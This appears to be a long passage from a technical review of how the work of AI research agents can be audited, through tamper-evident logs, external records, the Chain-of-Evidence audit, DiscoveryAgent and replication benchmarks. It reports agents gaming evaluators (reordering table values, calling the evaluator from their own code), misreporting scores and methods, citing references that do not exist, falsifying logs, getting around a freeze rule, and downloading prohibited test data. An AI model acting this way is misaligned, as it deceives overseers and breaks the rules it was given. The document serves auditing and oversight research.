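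A claim with perfect links can still be false, as the expert check of Kosmos's reports suggested. The record may accurately show how a claim was made even when the rule behind it was poor, such as a weak test of novelty. *From Fluent to Verifiable* describes a paper by The AI Scientist that presented higher accuracy as better training efficiency, although the computing cost had risen. The accuracy figure would pass a check of the numbers, and a reviewer would find the error only by comparing the paper's measure with the original goal of reducing cost. The record therefore needs a link to the goal as well.

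The checker also depends on the evidence it receives. If an agent invents measurements in a log and copies them correctly into the draft, every number in the draft will match the log.

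## Protecting the record from gaps and alteration

A provenance graph can look complete and still misrepresent what happened, because someone may have changed an entry afterwards, written a false one at the time, or left out an experiment. Cryptography works well for detecting later changes. To find false entries and missing experiments, an auditor usually needs a second record that the agent does not control.

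### Hash chains

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The writer corrects a mistake by adding another entry. Whoever administers the storage can usually still alter old entries, so readers need a way to detect changes.

The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. For a sound hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the current record and the previous hash:

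h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every record before it.

Suppose the log behind the false claim of a 4.2-point gain contains four records. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | Original hash | Hash after record 2 is edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experiment 7 starts | 3f9a | 3f9a |
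| 2 | New method: 82.5% (edited to 85.2%) | b071 | 5ce8 |
| 3 | Old method: 81.0% | 92d4 | e13b |
| 4 | Experiment 7 ends | 6a0c | 47f2 |

The edit turns a gain of 1.5 points into one of 4.2. If the forger leaves the hashes alone, record 2 no longer matches its hash, b071. If the forger replaces b071 with 5ce8, record 3 no longer matches its own hash, because that hash was computed from b071. The forger therefore has to recalculate every hash from record 2 onwards, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The new chain is consistent, so a reader who has only this log cannot detect the change.

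The forgery fails if a journal or another laboratory already holds the final hash, 6a0c, because the new chain ends in 47f2. That hash protects all four records but not any added later, so a laboratory has to deposit new hashes regularly.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these methods on a log of 10,000 simulated events. They edited the log at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed nine of the edits. It missed the edit to the last event because there was no later entry to check it against. The chain also exposed none of the forks, in which an operator keeps two consistent versions of a log and shows them to different people. Comparing the logs with hashes stored externally exposed every fork.

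### Merkle trees, signatures and timestamps

A Merkle tree lets a reader check one record without going through the whole log. The software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four records, then

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)).

To prove that the third record belongs to the log, the log's keeper supplies d and H(a, b). The reader computes c from the record, hashes it with d, hashes H(a, b) with the result, and compares the outcome with the lodged root. This proof needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million records therefore needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, already protects billions of website certificates in this way.

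The keeper digitally signs the root with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is the keeper's. This stops outsiders from forging the log, but the keeper can still sign a false one.

A trusted timestamp comes from a service that signs a file's hash together with the current time. It proves that the file existed by then, but not that a given event happened afterwards. A research plan with a Monday timestamp could describe an experiment that finished on Sunday. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026), which presents a record format for research agents, gives the same warning about timestamps and preregistration.

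Bindschaedler and colleagues also compared places to store a hash. For internal audits, they consider it sufficient to keep a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite. Organisations that trust the same intermediary can use a timestamp service or a public log. A public blockchain is useful when they cannot agree on an intermediary. The researchers projected a cost of $2.30 for 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, and about $6,900 on Ethereum itself. Most scientists could probably use a journal or university archive instead.

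### Why an intact log can still mislead

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the harness of a coding agent falsify its own log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness also computed a hash chain over the log. The chain correctly verified every time, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

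Gaps also occur by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5 had incomplete records. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none produced a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

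Careful reading does not reliably detect alterations. When Dai and colleagues made one subtle change to each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the intact ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the intact ones.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give a simple proof that reading a log more carefully cannot establish that it is complete. Suppose a laboratory says that its agent ran only five experiments, and the log lists five. The log would look the same if the agent had run fifty and recorded five. Any rule based only on this log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can never safely confirm the claim. An auditor could refute the claim with one authenticated experiment missing from the log, but confirming it requires a record in which every experiment would have appeared.

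### Records outside the agent's control

Dai and colleagues kept such a record at two points that a harness cannot bypass. A proxy logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another program logged processes and file changes on the computer. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the network allowed connections only through the proxy, and the harness could not write to either log. Software then checked the harness's record for missing events and for entries with no matching event.

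Using rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls also matched the outside log exactly. In a harder test, the harness sent the model a false result showing that a failed software test had passed. The proxy recorded the false result, but the process log exposed it in all 11 cases. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and a research agent that uses laboratory instruments would also need outside records of those instruments.

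In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe their company's research assistant. The application observes the agent's actions and logs them itself, including a hash of most files the agent reads or changes. The agent has no tool for writing to the log, but it could probably alter it anyway, because the log is a file in the project folder and the agent can run commands with the researcher's permissions. The log also omits software versions, random seeds and steps that run on rented cloud machines.

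Auditors can check an agent's log for missing experiments by comparing it with records kept for other purposes. Suppose the log lists 40 training jobs, while the scheduler that assigns jobs to a computing cluster lists 46. The auditor matches them by job number and finds 39 pairs, so seven jobs are missing from the log and one logged job never reached the cluster. Comparing only the totals would have suggested that six jobs were missing and none were invented. Cloud bills and model providers' usage records allow similar checks.

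These checks also have gaps. A job may contain hundreds of experiments, and a small experiment on a laptop leaves no bill. If several people and agents share an account, no one can tell from an extra job alone who started it. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example in which a mail server recorded four emails but the agent's log recorded only three. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth.

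Registering the plan before the run makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by the company IdeaHorizon, describes a platform that enforces this. An experiment cannot start until the agent has frozen a plan, which the platform hashes and timestamps. Any amendment needs a stated reason, and the original plan stays in the record. In one unattended study, the agent reported that its registered hypothesis was wrong.

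IdeaHorizon also describes how agents tried to get around such rules. After the platform refused to freeze a document, one agent saved it again, labelled as frozen. The platform now rejects that label. In a historical study with nothing to measure, another agent invented numerical thresholds because the form required them. A registered plan can therefore be genuine but meaningless. Someone who controls the computers could also run the experiment elsewhere before registering the plan. Withholding the test data until an outside party has received the plan would be a stronger safeguard.

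Custody by a third party protects against an operator who rewrites or deletes the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires readers to trust the operator. The custodian should hold a copy of the evidence as well as the hash, because nobody can rebuild a deleted file from its hash.

### The cost of tamper-evident logging

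Hashing takes little compute compared with running a language model. The full system in *Agent Flight Recorder* took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. For 10,000 events, this comes to about half a second and 5 megabytes. Sealing and signing a batch after every 100 events adds about three seconds.

Two other systems also had low overhead. *AuditWeave* (2026) could record about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, or about 22 microseconds per event, which was 93 times slower than adding entries to a plain list. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that also checks each action before it happens, and measured a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds per action, or 83 seconds for 10,000 actions.

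These measurements come from tools for agents in general. They leave out most of the staff time needed to run an independent logging service and investigate mismatches, and that time will probably cost more than the hashing.

Simple tools may be enough to detect changes. Luo damaged copies of 20 real data analyses in six ways, such as changing a measurement or deleting code. XScientist's combined checks detected all six kinds of damage, and so did ordinary Git, which had an intact copy for comparison. XScientist's extra structure is more useful for explaining how an experiment, a claim and a correction are connected.

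### Rules for regulated laboratories

Regulated laboratories faced many of these problems long before AI agents existed. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 has applied since 1997 to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, such as records of drug trials and manufacturing. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the time of each entry, change or deletion. A change must not hide the earlier value, and the laboratory must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself. The rule does not cover most academic research.

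The OECD principles of good laboratory practice cover non-clinical safety studies of drugs, pesticides and other chemicals for regulators. They require an approved plan before a study begins, quality assurance staff who do not work on that study, and a controlled archive. The laboratory must also keep a master schedule of its studies, so an inspector can ask what happened to any without a report. However, the schedule lists only whole studies, so it would not reveal gaps in the record of the thousands of trials an agent may run within one study.

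The ALCOA principles, which regulators use to explain data integrity, require data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. An extended version, ALCOA+, adds that data should be complete, consistent, enduring and available.

In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) show how an unregulated materials laboratory can fall short of these principles. Language models made 26% of the 7,710 entries and changes in its notebook over seven months. The audit trail marked these, but two programs shared one account, so the account name could not show which was responsible. The trail also did not keep overwritten numbers, which regulated pharmaceutical laboratories must preserve.

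People had caused problems too when they entered numbers by hand. Of 26 such numbers in six studies, 13 matched the attached files, four differed and nine had no counterpart. Penkov and Shen redesigned the notebook to record each number's source file and the version of the software that read the file. In two later studies recorded by agents, every stored number still matched its source.

Recent guidance on AI in regulated work mostly concerns individual models. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks companies to show that a model is credible for its specific use in a regulatory decision, but the guidance excludes drug discovery. A European draft from July 2025 on medicine manufacturing would limit critical uses to models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input, and it advises against language models for these uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus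 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is not a regulation, but it addresses agents directly. It asks developers to log rejected plans, and it asks organisations that use agents to protect their logs and make tampering evident.

### Confidentiality, deletion and storage

A full log may contain patient data, passwords or unpublished ideas. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore keeps the hashes separate from the encrypted contents and derives a different key for each event. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and check those events against the lodged root. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid logging it, but this omission is a real loss for science.

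A hash does not always hide what it was made from. If a test result can only be "positive" or "negative", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long, secret random number to the entry before hashing prevents this.

Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR can require an organisation to delete personal data, which is difficult in an append-only log. If the contents are encrypted, the operator can destroy the key and leave the hashes in place, so the chain can still be verified. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the operator has to destroy the key for a whole batch of events, because the software could otherwise derive the individual keys again. The operator must first re-encrypt any other events in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying the key satisfies the GDPR. Destroying it also prevents anyone from checking a claim against the encrypted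 data. When removing a name is enough, the laboratory can publish a redacted copy and log the reason for the redaction.

Storing file contents takes far more space than storing hashes. The outside log in *Hearsay* needed only 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, but took 2.78 times as much in practice because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. K-Dense BYOK marks files larger than 512 megabytes as unhashed and records their size and modification time instead. Many scientific datasets exceed that limit.

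Checks for missing runs need much less data than checks of results. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent record contain only the fields needed to decide whether the claim is true, with limits on access and retention. For the cluster jobs, these fields could be the job number, the account, and the start and end times. A hospital could often show an outside auditor that list without revealing anything about its patients.

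## Auditing a finished study against its record

An auditor can check a finished study only against the material its developers kept, which may be very little. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* examined a submission about strategies for getting AI-generated papers accepted, such as emphasising extraordinary performance gains. The strategies in the code matched those in the paper exactly. But the submission contained no raw outputs, intermediate data or history of when the experiments ran, so the auditor could not verify reported acceptance rates of 67% and 82%.

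In 2026, two research teams tried different ways around this problem. A Google team's Chain-of-Evidence audit needs only a paper, its code, its bibliography and a trusted program for scoring the code, so it can cover systems that kept poor records. DiscoveryAgent keeps, from the start, a detailed record that AI agents can search for evidence.

### The four checks of the Chain-of-Evidence audit

Meng and colleagues tested the audit on five problems from computer systems research, such as copying data between cloud providers at the lowest cost and scheduling database transactions so they finish sooner. Each problem comes with an evaluator, a fixed program that runs and scores proposed solutions.

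For the score check, a language model finds the main score in the paper. The auditors then run the submitted code on the evaluator five times and compare the results. This is easier than rebuilding a study from its text, because the code already exists.

The rules check looks for code that earns a high score without solving the problem, for example by storing the answers to known test cases. A language model reads the code, the evaluator and the task description five times, and the audit counts a violation if the model finds one in at least three readings.

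The reference check looks up every bibliography entry in four scholarly databases. A language model then compares the entry with the records found, which can expose a real identifier attached to an invented description. An entry with no matching record counts as hallucinated.

For the method check, a language model compares the paper's method section with the code, again several times with a majority vote. The paper may leave out details, but it fails if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm. One paper that failed came from AutoResearchClaw, a system that works through 23 fixed stages. The paper described a scheduling method called STAR, which estimates costs with a quick approximation, but the code ran the full simulation every time. Because the reported score was within about 3% of the re-run average, a reader who checked only the score might have trusted the description.

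### How closely the scores must agree

Some evaluators give a slightly different score each time, so the score check allows for noise:

tolerance = max(1%, 3σ / |mean|)

Here the mean and standard deviation (σ) are those of the five new scores. A paper passes if its score is within this percentage of the mean. The 1% minimum allows for small differences, such as those from rounding, even when all five runs agree.

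The STAR paper reported a score of 3,311, and the new runs averaged 3,214. The difference is 97, or 3.0% of the new runs' average. Whether the paper passes depends on how much the five scores varied. The values of σ below are invented.

| σ | 3σ / mean | Tolerance | Accepted scores | Does 3,311 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 1% | 3,182 to 3,246 | No |
| 30 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3,124 to 3,304 | No |
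| 40 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3,094 to 3,334 | Yes |

Meng and colleagues report that the paper narrowly failed, so the real σ must have been a little under 32.

The formula keeps honestly reported results from failing the audit because of noise, but it also lets some selectively reported results pass. If a system runs the same program 100 times and reports the best score, that score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, which is usually within the tolerance. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of σ, and the true value could easily be twice as large.

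The mismatches that failed the check suggest some selection. People confirmed 13 cases in which the paper and the code used the same measure but gave different values. Nine of the gaps were under 5%, small enough to come from noise, but all nine made the paper look better than the new runs did. Noise alone would have made some papers look worse.

### Results for 75 papers

The audit covered The AI Scientist-v2, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist, AI-Researcher and ScientistOne, which the Google team built. Each system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote three papers on each of the five problems. The score check left out one problem because its score depends partly on the computer's speed.

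| System | Scores verified | Methods that match the code | Hallucinated references | Papers that broke task rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5/12 | 5/15 | 0/159 | 10/15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5/12 | 3/15 | 3/196 | 0/15 |
| DeepScientist | 11/12 | 5/15 | 42/201 | 0/15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9/12 | 12/15 | 21/222 | 1/15 |
| ScientistOne | 12/12 | 14/15 | 0/337 | 0/15 |

A good result on one check does not reliably predict the results of others. DeepScientist's scores were almost all correct, but about a fifth of its references did not exist. It was instructed to retrieve citations from scholarly databases, yet the logs for all 15 papers contain no such search, and it had written every reference from memory. The audit could count the false references without the logs, but the logs made it possible to trace where they came from.

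AutoResearchClaw's three hallucinated references are a single entry that appears in three papers. It comes from the developers' hand-made list of important publications, which gives a real 2013 paper the wrong title. The larger problem was that the agent writing the papers never saw how the code worked. It made up names and methods from information about the experiments, so only three of the system's 15 papers matched their code.

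The method check produced 95 separate findings in 25 papers, excluding those from The AI Scientist-v2. In 49 of the findings, part of the described method was missing or did not work, and in 37 the code used a different kind of algorithm. The other nine, all from AutoResearchClaw, involved hidden switches between algorithms or code written to inflate the score.

A failed score check does not always mean that the reported score was false. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs could not run because they needed helper files that the submission lacked. Other scores were plainly wrong. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported 1,538,006.69 on a problem where scores run from 0 to 1. The system had substituted its own measure and used it to compare its method with a baseline, so the paper was internally consistent and gave readers little reason for suspicion.

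### A real score from the wrong experiment

One paper by The AI Scientist-v2, about placing language models on graphics processors, reported a score of 25.39, but the code selected for the paper scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues traced the higher number to an ablation experiment, which tested the method without one of its components.

The system had chosen its code from the first two stages of its search, before the ablations. But the language model that wrote the paper received summaries from all four stages and reported the better score, which was 11.4% above the actual score of the code it was supposed to describe.

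A checker that only searched the log for 25.39 would have found it and approved the claim. The score check caught the error because it ran the paper's code. An evidence link therefore has to identify both the number and the version of the code that produced it.

Three other papers by the same system had this problem. One reported a score 4.7% lower than its code produced, so the writing model did not always report the better number. Some of the errors may have occurred because the model was given too many results and not told which ones belonged to the final method.

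Two further mismatches came from the conditions of the re-run. The code tuned its own settings unless an environment variable, which is set outside the program, was on. The variable was off during the original search but on during the audit, which lowered one score from 26.26 to 22.34. A record of the environment would have explained the difference.

### How ScientistOne tags its evidence

Meng and colleagues designed ScientistOne to prevent these errors while it writes. It begins with an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log, a score file or a cited paper. A program checks that each item exists and that the main score is correct. A language model then looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and another model call revises the outline. This can happen twice before the system writes the full paper.

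A second component, the Claim Verifier, checks the finished draft, because rewording can introduce new errors. It compares numbers with the log and method descriptions with the relevant part of the log. A language model judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports the claim. ScientistOne then rewrites or removes the claims that fail.

Its 15 papers contained 639 numerical claims, of which 627 (98.1%) matched their tagged evidence. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the checking software. For example, it read the memory size in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result and compared it with an unrelated line. People who inspected the failures found at most four real mismatches.

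The check accepts differences of up to 5%, which makes the 98.1% less reassuring. The check would miss the swapped digits in the Argonne example, because 87.4 is 3.2% above 84.7. A stricter limit would catch this error, but the software would then need to handle deliberate rounding separately.

ScientistOne removes the tags from the final paper, so readers need the tagged draft to follow them. Meng and colleagues have released 21 of its papers with the code that solves the problems. The tags also did not prevent every false description. One paper described a search guided by a language model, but its code used fixed routing rules and never called a model.

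### Reasons for caution about the comparison

The team that built ScientistOne, the best-scoring system, also designed the audit. ScientistOne follows the standard that the audit measures, and it discards candidate programs flagged for breaking the rules before it writes a paper. This is good engineering, but it gives ScientistOne an advantage over systems whose developers had other goals. It also leads the best baseline by only one paper on the score check and two on the method check, and either lead could be due to chance. An outside team would need to repeat the audit with systems whose developers did not know the checks in advance.

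The AI Scientist-v2 was a poor fit for the tasks. It normally trains neural networks, and most of its first runs tried to do that here. Meng and colleagues therefore rewrote its goals and many of its instructions. The new goals included testing several settings, and in ten runs the system tested them by calling the evaluator from inside its own code, which broke the rules. The team advises leaving this system out of comparisons on rules and methods.

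The team also changed how The AI Scientist-v2's final code was selected but did not regenerate the papers, so a paper could describe a different program from the one audited. Meng and colleagues still consider the system's score results valid. The 25.39 case is well documented, but the change in selection makes the count of 5 out of 12 harder to interpret.

The rules and method checks depend on judgments by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that wrote all the papers. A majority vote can miss a lot, as one kind of cheating shows. The task was to arrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work from one row to the next. Three systems inflated their scores by reordering values within rows, which broke the link between values and columns. The evaluator did not detect this because it counted only rows and characters.

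A majority of the five judges flagged AI-Researcher, but only two flagged DeepScientist and one flagged ScientistOne. ScientistOne's official result of no violations therefore omits a violation that its own developers describe. If one vote had been enough to count a violation, AutoResearchClaw would have had three, and DeepScientist and ScientistOne one each.

This problem may grow as systems get more attempts. As ScientistOne was allowed to test more versions of each solution, the share of candidates flagged for cheating on the table problem rose from almost none to about 50%, and then to about 70% at the highest limit. These figures come from single runs, so they show only a rough trend.

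People reviewed everything that the score, rules and reference checks flagged, and removed false alarms. For the method check, they reviewed only a sample. Nobody measured how many errors the audit missed, so the true failure rates are probably higher.

The reference check also confirms only that a cited paper exists, not that it supports the sentence citing it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* requires the auditor to read the source and confirm that it supports the claim. The auditor must also verify each suspected error before changing the report, which should keep it from changing correct text because of a false alarm.

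Another version of the Google study, covering 60 papers from four systems, gives different figures. Between 4% and 25% of the other systems' references were hallucinated, and at most two of each system's 15 papers matched their code. ScientistOne had no hallucinated references among 830, but only seven of its 15 papers matched their code. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, use the 75-paper figures in Google's account of 30 July and call the system an experimental prototype.

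Dropping one system would reduce 75 papers to 60, but the other results don't match any four systems in the table, so the papers, the judging or both must have changed. ScientistOne has no hallucinated references in either version, but its score for matching methods falls from 14 to 7 out of 15. That score is too unstable to treat as a fixed property of the system.

### How DiscoveryAgent keeps its record

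The Chain-of-Evidence audit examines a system's final submission. Queen and colleagues built DiscoveryAgent so that an auditor can also examine the steps that led to it. DiscoveryAgent works in rounds, each usually testing one hypothesis. A lead agent sends queries to other agents, which run analyses or search the literature and report back.

After every query, the software saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the results so far, the current report and the settings. It also saves a human-readable version. Git separately stores the code, data and figures, with each version labeled by round and query. An auditor can match the two records to see what information and files the agents had at a given moment.

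Scientists can ask an audit agent about this record. A read-only version of the agent can search the files but cannot edit them or rerun the research. A second version can run code to reproduce a result or try a new analysis. It saves its work in a separate folder to keep it distinct from the original.

### Finding false claims in three records

Queen and colleagues tested how well an AI auditor can use such a record. They had DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent build programs that classify variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. They then took 50 claims from each final report and corrupted 25 of them, repeating this with five different selections.

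There were eight kinds of corruption: changing a number, changing a sample size, exaggerating an effect, strengthening the interpretation of a result, removing a limitation, and misstating a method, a validation procedure or the statistical significance of a result. Claude models made the changes, and GPT-5.6-Sol, a model from a different company, audited the claims. It labelled each one as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as finding an error.

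The auditor reached an F1 score of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record and 0.268 with the report alone. An auditor that finds 24 of 25 false claims and wrongly flags one sound claim would score 0.96. Luo and colleagues found a smaller difference in 2025, with a weaker judge and different errors.

The score without the record is well below the 0.67 that an auditor would get by flagging everything, but a cautious auditor can also score low. One that finds four false claims, raises no false alarms and marks the rest "uncertain" scores only 0.28. "Uncertain" may be the right answer when there is no evidence to check, but this test gives no credit for it.

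The same auditor did less well with the records from Kosmos and the coding agent, even though it had access to their files. One corruption in the Kosmos report raised the reported share of stars with data in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the dataset summary pointed to another file for the correct figure. In the coding agent's report, a corruption removed a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate its model. All three audits missed this. The evidence was in the record but scattered over several experiments.

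DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after Queen and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the errors, as rated by other language models. This supports their view that organisation matters as well as completeness. But the comparison covers one study per system, on one dataset, and DiscoveryAgent's developers designed the test.

### The study with human reviewers

Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people. They produced a paper from an early DiscoveryAgent run on ProteinGym, a benchmark for predicting how mutations affect a protein's function. They used language models to generate 75 possible errors to insert, then removed duplicates, the easiest errors and those that seemed almost impossible to find, which left 36.

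Eight machine learning researchers then had an hour to find errors. Four received the paper and the code, and the other four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Average number of different inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

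The ratio between 3.50 and 0.25 is 14, but it is very unstable because the group without audit agents found only one inserted error in total. If the group had found a second, the ratio would have been 7.

The researchers with only the paper and code also could not use any AI tools, including ordinary coding assistants, so some of the benefit may have come from having an AI model to search the code rather than from the checkpoints. A third group with a coding assistant but no checkpoints could have separated these effects.

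Even with the audit agent, reviewers found only about 10% of the 36 errors on average. An hour is a short time to review a long technical paper, but a realistic limit for a busy reviewer. Findings that matched no inserted error may still have been correct, since the paper could have had other faults.

The reviewers also had to check the audit agent. In one session, it flagged a statistical inconsistency, and the reviewer pointed to a figure that seemed to support the paper. The agent then found that the two numbers measured different quantities and withdrew the objection. A reviewer who had copied the agent's initial objection would have reported an error that did not exist.

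### Test data found during the audits

The ProteinGym project also produced a real case of leakage. DiscoveryAgent's instructions prohibited downloading test data, but in one autonomous run it used stored predictions of how mutations affect proteins. An audit agent traced these predictions to a download of ProteinGym's test data and identified the round in which it happened.

Every round had a checkpoint, so Queen and colleagues restarted from the end of round 5. They blocked web addresses known to hold ProteinGym results and tightened the restrictions on which files the agent could open. Later audits of this run, and of one guided by a scientist, found no further access to test data. Restarting there preserved five rounds of useful work, but blocking known addresses cannot stop an agent from finding the same data elsewhere.

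Queen and colleagues found a similar problem with Kosmos, which had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet during its ProteinGym run. They excluded Kosmos from the comparison on this task, although DiscoveryAgent got a second attempt after its leak. The published ranking therefore doesn't show how well Kosmos would have done without the labels.

A score check could easily miss this kind of leakage, because a final program that still has the leaked predictions will give the same high score each time anyone runs it. The rules check might also miss it, since a file of stored predictions can look harmless to a judge who does not know where it came from. To trace the file to the download, the judge needs the history of the run.

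### What the two designs can catch

| Problem | Chain-of-Evidence audit | Audit agents with DiscoveryAgent's record |
|---|---|---|
| A score that the code does not produce | Runs the code again | Can search the record or, with permission, run the code |
| A reference that does not exist | Looks up every reference | Not tested; the read-only agent cannot open web pages |
| A method that differs from the code | Compares the two | Compares the two and can see earlier versions |
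| Test data obtained during the run | May find it if the submitted code reveals it | Can trace it if the record includes the download |
| A missing limitation | No specific check | Can compare the report with earlier results |
| A poor scientific assumption | No specific check | Can help an expert find and test it |

The Chain-of-Evidence audit is easier to apply to many systems because every paper gets the same checks and developers do not have to adopt a new record format. But the score check needs a trusted evaluator, which most research questions lack. Audit agents can investigate a wider range of questions, although the results depend on which questions the auditor asks. A laboratory could run the routine checks on every paper and use audit agents to check the most important claims against the full record.

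Neither design establishes that a study's conclusions are true. In the test with 50 claims, Queen and colleagues treated the 25 claims they had not changed as correct. If astronomers had mislabelled many of the stars in the dataset, the original report and the record would contain the same wrong accuracy, and the auditor would earn credit for calling the claim "supported". An auditor that found the bad labels and flagged the claim would lose points for a false alarm.

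The test also contained far more errors than a typical report should, so wrong flags would make up a larger share of all flags in practice. If five of a report's 100 claims are false, an auditor that catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones will be wrong in nearly half of its flags. Real errors may be harder to recognise than inserted ones, because an inserted error contradicts a record that was consistent before the change.

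Experts using audit agents found some deeper errors in a genetics study, though Queen and colleagues did not measure how many errors went undetected. In one round, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes beginning with "CD" became one family. This grouping made no biological sense and undermined the round's conclusion. Checking the report's numbers against the log would not have revealed the error.

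In the same study, DiscoveryAgent reported that a class of genes with many connections was rich in possible drug targets. When a later analysis with audit agents controlled for how thoroughly scientists had already studied each gene, most of the association weakened, and only the link with small-molecule drugs remained. The original record had no evidence against the broader claim because DiscoveryAgent had never tested whether prior research attention explained the association.

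## Benchmarks that test whether agents can reproduce published results

Most published papers come with no record of how their authors did the work. An auditor can still try to reproduce the results, and several benchmarks measure how well AI agents do this. The benchmarks differ mainly in what the agent receives, from working code to the paper alone.

### CORE-Bench: running code that works

CORE-Bench (2024) uses papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Its developers confirmed beforehand that each paper's code would run. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, but no instructions for setting up the software. It has to install the dependencies, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as which line in a plot ends highest.

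Early agents often got stuck on conflicts between software versions. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that later agents got past this problem. Nicholas Carlini submitted a harness based on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that solved nearly every task after a few grading errors were corrected by hand. Nadgir and colleagues then searched the best agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both.

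One benchmark question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default order of colours. Another asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key gave the lowest. A third seemed to have a fixed answer because the developers' three test runs had agreed, but two more runs gave different results. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough for these faults to matter.

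The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them, and several others solved 38. Agents also reached 100% on a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Running released code that works is therefore nearly solved for good agents, at least for studies of this size.

Scores still depend heavily on the harness and its version. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI but 51.3% with CORE-Agent, an open-source harness. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with an earlier version of Codex CLI than with a later one.

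The logs also show that agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of a fault and fixed it, compared with 68% when they abandoned the original code and wrote their own.

### PaperBench: rebuilding a study from the paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) without access to the authors' code. Agents must understand each paper's method, write the code and run the experiments. The papers' authors helped write a rubric for each one, which repeatedly divides the work until each part can be graded separately. The rubrics contain 8,316 such parts in total.

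The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. On a subset of the papers, doctoral students in machine learning did better than the models. These scores are outdated because the models are from 2024 and early 2025.

The 21.0% also includes partial credit, so it is not the share of papers reproduced. If a rubric had ten equally weighted items, for example, an agent that wrote seven parts of the code correctly but never obtained the paper's result could still score 70%. A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code, without running it or checking any results (*What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, 2025).

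### RECLAIM: whatever the authors released

CORE-Bench leaves out papers without working code, and PaperBench withholds the code from every agent. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, instead gave agents each paper with whatever its authors had released. The benchmark has 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine learning conference, in three tiers:

- **Run:** the authors released code, data and trained model weights.
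- **Retrain:** they released code and data but no weights, so the agent has to train the model.
- **Reimplement:** they released no code, so the agent has to write it, using public data.

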